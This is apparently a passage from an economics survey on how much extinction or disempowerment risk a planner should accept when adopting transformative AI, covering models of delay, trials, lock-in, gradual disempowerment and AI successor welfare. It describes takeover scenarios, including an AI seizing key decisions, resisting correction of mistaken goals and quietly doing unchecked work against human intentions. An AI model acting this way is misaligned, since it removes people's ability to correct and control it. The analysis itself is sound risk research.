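Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in output, and their planner is risk-neutral. At the top of their range, the damage is close to the six years' consumption at which Jones values a year of life, so it is roughly comparable in scale to extinction. The main difference is that in their model society survives the disaster, some sectors recover, and keeping the technology out of a sector protects it. If one deployed system could kill everyone, the first sector to adopt it would put the whole population at risk.

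Their assumptions also rule out the growth rates in Jones's model. Their planner values every unit of output equally, so the discount rate must exceed the growth rate to keep welfare finite. Growth of 10 percent would require a discount rate above 10 percent.

Their learning process can still be combined with Jones's utility functions. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is deadly, in which case adopting it kills everyone at once. If it is deadly, researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of discovering this without anyone using it, and society refuses the AI if they do. The next table shows how long the planner should wait in the common baseline.

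| Growth with AI | Best wait, γ = 1 | Best wait, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | 73 years |
| 30% | None | 64 years |

In this case, faster growth shortens the wait before adopting AI. With γ = 2, extinction would destroy almost the same amount of welfare however fast AI makes the economy grow, much as when the damage is fixed. Under logarithmic utility, faster growth increases the loss from extinction, but it also greatly increases the welfare lost to delay.

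The 73-year wait also reflects the value of keeping the decision open. By year 55, the probability that the AI is deadly has fallen far enough that the planner would adopt it if it had to make a final choice then. But the planner waits another 18 years because the evidence is still improving and, thanks to ordinary growth, little is lost by waiting.

### Evidence that comes only from use

The case for waiting is weaker if people can't learn about AI's harms just by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that people discover harms by using AI. He calls learning that happens over time without use "lab learning" and attributes Acemoglu and Lensman's preference for delay to that assumption.

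The model in the manuscript version, Gans (2024), has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose both periods count equally, and full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. If learning were impossible, the planner would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent.

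Now suppose the probability is 28 percent and people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.12 in the first period but reveals the truth. There is a 72 percent chance that AI is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected total is 0.60. The planner would accept a probability of harm of up to 40 percent. (This limit follows from the payoffs in the manuscript, whose printed formula has a sign error.)

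If adoption is irreversible, the same planner starts with only 43 percent of the economy, and the expected gain shrinks to 0.03. The planner never starts if the probability is above about 29 percent. At 20 percent, the best initial share is two-thirds, whereas a planner who could not learn would adopt everywhere at once. The table gives Gans's general results for how the chance to learn affects early adoption.

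| Source of evidence | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Encourages it | Slows an optimist, can encourage a pessimist |
| Time | No effect | Slows an optimist, no effect on a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more. Early use makes most sense when laboratory tests miss the harm, but people can detect it quickly in practice and then withdraw the technology. Gans's example is AI in schools, where the effect on students' motivation depends on how teachers and students adapt.

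Gans applies the argument mainly to job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, from which society can recover. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments rather than a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A regulator may not know whether waiting or using a technology reveals more about its dangers, or how much an AI company already knows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works reasonably well in all these cases. In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and a company decides how far to scale it up in each period. Both scaling up and waiting can produce evidence, but scaling up is irreversible.

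The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets more of the gains if the technology is good or bears less of the harm if it is bad. The regulator can set taxes, subsidies or limits that depend on the date, the company's past choices and the regulator's own evidence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. At each date, the regulator calculates how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. The company may scale up less than this, but not more. The limit rises faster after good news and can stop rising after bad news.

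The proof compares the outcome under the speed limit with direct control by the regulator. No policy can guarantee more than direct control would achieve, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. If a company that likes gambling stays below the limit, either because it has seen bad news or because it wants to keep its options open, society also benefits from its caution.

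A second theorem shows that, if there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The others set the same limit but may reward the company for moving closer to it. The regulator would later do better by removing that reward, because a company with bad news would then stop sooner. In the earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), only use produces evidence, and the corresponding policy is a quota that changes with the regulator's beliefs.

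Neither theorem determines how fast the limit should rise, which depends on the regulator's beliefs and patience and on the size of the harms. The policy also works only if the regulator can enforce it. The guarantee does not directly cover extinction, because the model assumes that the payoff in each period depends on the state and current level of the technology and that the company can always respond to later evidence, whereas extinction would end both the payoffs and the learning.

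### A small trial of an AI that may be deadly

Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of being deadly and is otherwise perfectly safe. In the first period, which lasts a year, society can run a small trial. The trial has a 50 percent chance of revealing whether the AI is deadly and otherwise shows nothing. In the second period, society adopts the AI or refuses it. The table shows expected welfare in the common baseline with γ = 2.

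| Policy | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Adopt immediately | 307.5 |
| Refuse forever | 325.0 |
| Run a harmless trial, then choose | 332.2 |
| Same trial, but a deadly AI has a 22% chance of killing everyone during it | 325.0 |
| Trial in which a deadly AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and gives no other warning | 308.8 |

The harmless trial is worth 7.2 years of consumption, or about $288,000 per person, because the planner would otherwise refuse the AI, and the trial gives a 45 percent chance of learning that the AI is safe and adopting it a year later. The trial is worth more, about $570,000 per person, to a planner with logarithmic utility. That planner would otherwise adopt immediately, and the trial may reveal that the AI is deadly in time to refuse it.

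Real trials often produce only warnings, and the absence of a warning does not prove that the AI is safe. If such a trial detects half of deadly AIs, seeing no warning lowers the probability that the AI is deadly from 10 to 5.3 percent. That is still above the planner's cutoff, so the planner refuses the AI with or without a warning, and the trial is worthless. The trial must detect at least 55 percent of deadly AIs before it can change the decision. If it detects 80 percent, it is worth about $320,000 per person.

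The trial is less valuable if it could itself cause extinction. With γ = 2, its value falls to zero when a deadly AI would have a 22 percent chance of killing everyone during the trial, which makes the trial's overall extinction risk 2.2 percent. If the trial is more dangerous than that, refusing the AI outright is better, even though the trial would produce useful evidence if people survived.

If the first warning is the catastrophe itself, it comes too late to act on, so the trial cannot help, however dangerous the AI is. People who survive the trial have reason to think the AI is safer than they first thought. But if they then adopt it, the total chance of extinction is still 10 percent, because a deadly AI that does not kill them during the trial will kill them afterwards. If they refuse it, they have risked extinction for nothing.

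Gradual use has the same problem if survival is the only evidence about the danger. Suppose the annual extinction hazard in Jones's run-then-stop model is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. If the hazard were known to be 1 percent, the average of the two, his planner with logarithmic utility would stop after 40 years. Under uncertainty, each year of survival makes the zero-hazard case more likely, so the planner never stops and the total extinction risk approaches 50 percent. With γ = 2, uncertainty lengthens the optimal run only from 4.5 to 5 years.

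A useful trial therefore has to produce warnings that people survive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which a computer system can either act or do nothing and some mistakes are irreparable. Plaut's algorithm experiments only where an error is guaranteed not to be catastrophic, which limits it to situations close to familiar ones. Before running a trial of transformative AI, people would need good evidence that they could contain the trial.

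## Disempowerment and permanent bad outcomes short of extinction

An AI could make the future permanently bad without killing anyone. People might survive but stay poor forever, or live comfortably under a system they can never again change. A model whose only outcomes are extinction and success leaves out both possibilities, so it needs a third outcome.

### A gamble with three outcomes

Let x be the probability that adopting AI leads to extinction, and l the probability that it leads to a bad lock-in, a state that people survive but can never leave. Write U_L for welfare per person in that state. Extinction still scores zero, so the planner adopts if

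(1 − x − l)U_AI + l U_L ≥ U_0.

Dividing by U_AI and rearranging gives

x + l(1 − U_L/U_AI) ≤ δ*,

where δ* is the cutoff for extinction alone. The bracket measures how bad lock-in is compared with extinction. It is zero if lock-in is as good as success, one if life in it is no better than death, and above one if life in it is worse than death.

In the common baseline with γ = 2 and no extinction risk, a lock-in that freezes consumption at today's level forever gives welfare of 300. This is 25 less than without AI, because people lose ordinary growth. Success would give 16.7 more than without AI. The planner therefore accepts up to a 40 percent chance of lock-in, or odds of 16.7 to 25. The next table gives the limits for lock-ins with lower consumption, with and without a 2 percent risk of extinction.

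| Consumption in lock-in, forever | γ = 2, x = 0 | γ = 2, x = 2% | γ = 1, x = 0 | γ = 1, x = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level ($40,000 a year) | 40% | 24% | 80% | 76% |
| Half ($20,000) | 18% | 10.7% | 70% | 66% |
| A quarter ($10,000) | 8.7% | 5.1% | 63% | 59% |
| A seventh ($5,700) | 4.9% | 2.9% | 58% | 54% |
| A tenth ($4,000) | 3.4% | 2.0% | 55% | 52% |

With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of today's consumption, so the highest risk of lock-in the planner accepts at that level equals the extinction cutoff of 4.9 percent. A 2 percent extinction risk reduces the risk of lock-in the planner will accept by 41 percent (2/4.9), whatever the kind of lock-in. Under logarithmic utility, the reduction is only 5.5 percent.

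A mild lock-in, in which consumption stays at today's level permanently, is 12 percent as bad as extinction with γ = 2 and 45 percent as bad under logarithmic utility. The logarithmic figure is higher because most of the value of the future with AI then comes from growth, which the lock-in would prevent. A planner with logarithmic utility still accepts a much higher chance of lock-in than one with γ = 2, since success is worth so much more under logarithmic utility.

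### Outcomes worse than extinction

With γ = 2, the planner prefers extinction to survival at less than a seventh of today's consumption. By the same measure, being permanently stuck at $4,000 per person a year is 1.4 times as bad as extinction, though Jones's utility function is unreliable at such low incomes.

Low consumption also poorly represents the futures that people have most reason to fear. A utility function that depends only on consumption would assign very high utility to the life of a rich person in constant pain. Growiec and Prettner allow no lives worse than death in their model, but their list of possible harms includes physical or mental suffering in a dystopia run by AI.

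The number of people in each future matters too. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a philosophical study of how to value very large populations, describes the futures most worth avoiding as ones with huge numbers of people whose lives are not worth living. If a lock-in at $4,000 a year had a thousand times as many people as the other outcomes, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept only a 0.011 percent chance of it. If success also brought a thousand times as many people, the limit would be 69 percent. The planner's tolerance therefore depends mainly on which future would have more people, and nobody has good evidence about that.

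### Paths to doom

To work out how likely the bad outcomes are, Growiec and Prettner break them down into a tree with four questions:

- Does transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people, arrive within the period considered? They call the probability p1.
- If so, does it take over the most important decisions? (p2)
- If it takes over, do its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start? (p3)
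- If its goals are good at first, does it resist correction when they later turn out to be wrong? (p4)

The probability of doom is the sum of the two paths that end badly:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the first path contributes 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner also set p1 to 100 percent, p2 and p3 to 30 percent, and p4 to 50 percent, which gives about 20 percent. They list such combinations beside well-known people's public estimates, including Yoshua Bengio's for the first and Dario Amodei's for the second. Those people gave only the totals. Growiec and Prettner chose the four components as illustrations and know of no survey that has asked experts for them.

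Two scenarios with the same p(doom) can differ in growth and welfare, and this can change the planner's decision. Suppose that AI raises growth to 5 percent if people stay in charge and to 10 percent if a takeover goes well, and that every doom is immediate extinction. Under logarithmic utility, building the AI (so that p1 no longer matters) gives expected welfare of 281 in the first scenario and 355 in the second, compared with 350 without AI. The planner therefore builds the AI only in the second scenario, where the gain is small.

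The planner would do even better by building the AI and keeping people in charge, which gives a welfare of 425. If that is possible, the planner would accept a takeover for its extra growth only if the risk of doom from it were at most 23 percent under logarithmic utility, or 1.7 percent with γ = 2. However, Growiec and Prettner doubt that people could stay in charge for long.

They describe five ways in which an AI that has taken over could cause doom. In the simplest, the AI pursues something unrelated to people, such as making paperclips, and uses up the energy and materials they need. An AI with too narrow a goal provides only some of what people need, perhaps plenty of goods but no fresh water or breathable air. This failure may appear only once the AI invents a way to produce the goods it counts without the ones it ignores. An AI with too wide a goal counts something lethal as consumption,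 such as a new drug that brings bliss and addiction. The other two failures are the growing side effects and the sudden breakdown discussed in earlier sections.

The narrow and wide goals lead to extinction because Growiec and Prettner choose examples that people cannot survive. The same errors could instead leave people alive but disempowered. If the AI ignored self-government rather than oxygen, people would still have what they needed to survive, but they would have no say in how they lived.

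Even a well-meaning AI could lock in a future that many people would hate. Growiec and Prettner compare three goals it might have. An AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare would prefer a small population, and could use anything from birth control to killing to get it. One that cared only about the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) expects that whichever laboratory wins the race to build such an AI will impose its own preferences on humanity's entire future.

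### Scoring doom as zero

Growiec and Prettner define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control for good. But when they calculate how much risk to accept, they assign both outcomes a value of zero. With γ = 1.5, 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance of doom. If doom instead meant living at today's consumption forever, and the planner valued it by that consumption, the limit with the same parameters would be 73 percent.

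Neither figure is a sensible limit for disempowerment in general. In the first, a comfortable life without power counts as no better than death, and in the second, power has no weight. The figures are so far apart because the calibration puts people today so close to the ceiling on utility that a lock-in at today's consumption reduces it only slightly.

Estimates of existential risk combine extinction with permanent bad outcomes short of it. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from AI by 2100 at about 10 percent. In the common baseline with γ = 2, a 10 percent risk is twice the cutoff if it is all extinction, slightly too high if it is all lock-in at a quarter of today's consumption, and easily acceptable if it is all lock-in at today's level. A planner using a single p(doom) therefore needs to know how much of it is extinction, how much is lock-in,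 and at what level of consumption.

### Gradual loss of control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control without a sudden takeover. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI replaces most human work, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that put AI in charge outcompete those that keep people in charge, and can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

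Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The planner can treat this as permanently low consumption. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less influence over an economy that mostly serves AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall.

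The standard models do not measure that loss. If output grows at 10 percent a year and people's share of it shrinks by 8 percent a year, their consumption still grows at 2 percent. After 50 years they receive less than 2 percent of what the economy produces, but each person consumes 2.7 times as much as today. U_L then equals U_0, and with no extinction risk the planner would accept any probability of this outcome.

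It is hard to judge how likely disempowerment is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. A war, a financial crisis or a political backlash might interrupt both trends.

Temporary dependence is not lock-in either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so the probability l should cover only the cases in which they lose that power too.

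*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how people might lose control of AI without choosing to. Some people stay able to live without AI, but have fewer offspring in normal generations as a result. When AI systems fail, only they reproduce. In the simplest version of the model, the share of independent people that maximises long-run population growth is the chance of failure in a generation divided by the proportion by which independence reduces offspring. If AI fails in 1 percent of generations and independence reduces offspring by 10 percent, this share is 10 percent. If AI fails a tenth as often, it is 1 percent. That would be enough independent people to keep the population going after a failure, but might be too few to keep AI under control.

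### Rich, safe and without control

The planner might value control simply because it protects people's standard of living. Suppose consumption grows 10 percent a year, but people depend on an AI that might one day cut them off, leaving them with a quarter of today's consumption forever. With γ = 2, this future is better than going without AI only if the annual chance of being cut off is below 0.18 percent. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that nothing would force such an economy to keep supporting people, the chance could easily be higher.

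The harder case is one in which people are rich, healthy and safe forever but never again decide anything important about their collective future. In the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, this counts simply as a success. It even fits the best outcome in Growiec and Prettner's tree, an AI takeover that goes well. People in that outcome have permanently given up control, but its welfare score includes no deduction for the loss.

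A planner who thinks something has gone wrong in this case has to change the measure of welfare, most directly by adding a separate term for self-government. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) makes each person's welfare depend on consumption, on rights that protect their autonomy, and on the institutions they live under. Perrier's reasons are that satisfying a desire someone else has manufactured is not as good as satisfying one's own, and that people value freedom of choice for its own sake.

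In the simplest version, losing self-government lowers utility by a fixed amount a in every year. (The value of a year of life already includes whatever self-government Americans have now, so the planner subtracts a from the disempowered future and leaves the others alone.) The highest acceptable chance of rich disempowerment is then

l* = r(U_AI − U_0)/a.

In the baseline with γ = 2, the highest chance of disempowerment the planner accepts is one-third divided by a, the yearly value of self-government as a multiple of annual consumption. If self-government is worth as much as annual consumption, the limit is 33 percent. If it is worth three times annual consumption, half the value of life itself, the limit is 11 percent. If it is worth less than a third of annual consumption, about $13,300 per person a year, the planner would accept certain disempowerment in return for the growth. Under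 logarithmic utility, that threshold is $160,000 per person a year.

Nobody knows the value of a. Perrier gives no estimate, and the paper's main theorem compares only outcomes under the same institutions, so it does not rank a self-governing society against one that has lost control. Asking people what they would pay to keep their own influence would not reveal the value either, because one citizen among millions has very little influence. What they would lose together may be worth far more than the sum of their answers.

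A planner could avoid the estimate by refusing to trade self-government for wealth at all. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) partly takes this approach. It defines economic value to include people's ability to leave, object and revise their aims, and it denies that gains automatically make up for violating basic rights. However, an absolute refusal would forbid any AI with even a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent disempowerment. It might also forbid going without AI, since a human dictatorship could become permanent too.

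The model could also lower the ceiling on utility for people without control. If they can never be better off than Americans are today, however much they consume, the planner accepts up to a 40 percent chance of disempowerment with γ = 2, as in the first row of the lock-in table. If the ceiling is the utility of a person with twice today's consumption, the limit is 92 percent. Oddly, this approach implies that losing control harms only people rich enough to consume above the level where the ceiling applies.

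The planner could instead count the loss of future options. People who keep control can correct their society's mistakes. Suppose disempowered people discover after 50 years that their way of life is no better than living on a quarter of today's consumption, and that a self-governing society would have noticed and changed it. With γ = 2, AI is still better than no AI, even if disempowerment is certain, as long as the chance of such a mistake is below 23 percent. If the discovery comes after 100 years, the limit rises to 62 percent because the later loss is discounted more.

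This explains why an irreversible choice is worse than the same choice if it could be reversed, without assigning a value to self-government. But it treats control only as a means of correcting mistakes. A sufficiently wise AI might correct them better than people would, in which case losing control would be an improvement. If life stays good forever, there is no mistake to correct, so the option has no value and only the separate term counts the loss of control.

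### Counting the welfare of AI successors

So far only human welfare has counted. If AI systems also have welfare, a future in which they replace people might still have some value. Growiec allows for this by distinguishing the future of humanity from the future of human civilisation, which machines could carry on after people were gone.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the choice into a single number. They begin with AI work that nobody has checked and that does not do what people wanted. Its volume is

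X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a,

where L_a is the total amount of AI labour, s_v is the share that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the AI follows human intentions. If people can verify half the work and τ is 0.9, X_A is 5 percent of AI labour. It uses real resources and may look productive for years. Their examples include a teaching program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers, so that they learn less.

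Total welfare in their model is

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λV(X_A)] dt,

where C_Y is human consumption, V is the value of the AI activity to the AI systems themselves, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, AI is a tool and X_A is pure waste, which Catalini and colleagues call the parasite view. At λ = 1, the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and X_A is their consumption. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the outcome bad, provided the AI civilisation did well enough.

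Catalini and colleagues do not calculate how this weight changes the acceptable extinction risk. Let S be the welfare of an AI civilisation. If it exists only when people have died out, extinction scores λS instead of zero, and the cutoff becomes

δ* = (U_AI − U_0)/(U_AI − λS).

If the AI civilisation exists whether or not people survive, it adds λS to both outcomes of adoption, and the cutoff is

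δ* = (U_AI + λS − U_0)/U_AI.

The table assumes that S is as large as the welfare of people in a successful future.

| Weight on AI welfare (λ) | AIs replace people, γ = 2 | AIs exist either way, γ = 2 | AIs replace people, γ = 1 | AIs exist either way, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 14.9% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 55% | 73% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

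A small weight on AI welfare hardly changes the cutoff if AIs would only replace people. It changes the cutoff much more if AIs would exist whether or not people survive, because adoption then creates a second population whose welfare does not depend on human survival. With γ = 2, the planner would accept certain human extinction once the weight, λ, reaches 0.95. Under logarithmic utility, the threshold is 0.64.

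Those thresholds fall in proportion if the AI civilisation is larger. With a thousand times as much welfare, a weight of less than 0.001 would be enough for a planner with γ = 2 to accept certain extinction. Houlden's version of Jones's model counts digital minds as additional population, which in effect gives them full weight. A planner who adds up welfare in this way can treat human survival as a minor consideration, even if they think machines are very unlikely to matter morally.

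The result also depends on AI systems having good lives. If S is negative and equal in magnitude to human welfare in a successful future, a planner with γ = 2 who gives AI welfare a weight above 0.05 would refuse AI even if it posed no danger to people.

Both calculations need an estimate of AI systems' welfare, and the amount of work they do or energy they use does not provide one. Perrier separates acting independently from having welfare, and sorts AI systems into tools, delegates that act for someone else, agents, and beings with moral standing. Only the last two have welfare that counts. A system could run most of the economy and still be a tool or a delegate, in which case V would be zero whatever the size of X_A. Catalini and colleagues leave λ as a philosophical choice, but the planner would also have to find out whether the AI systems have any welfare to weigh.
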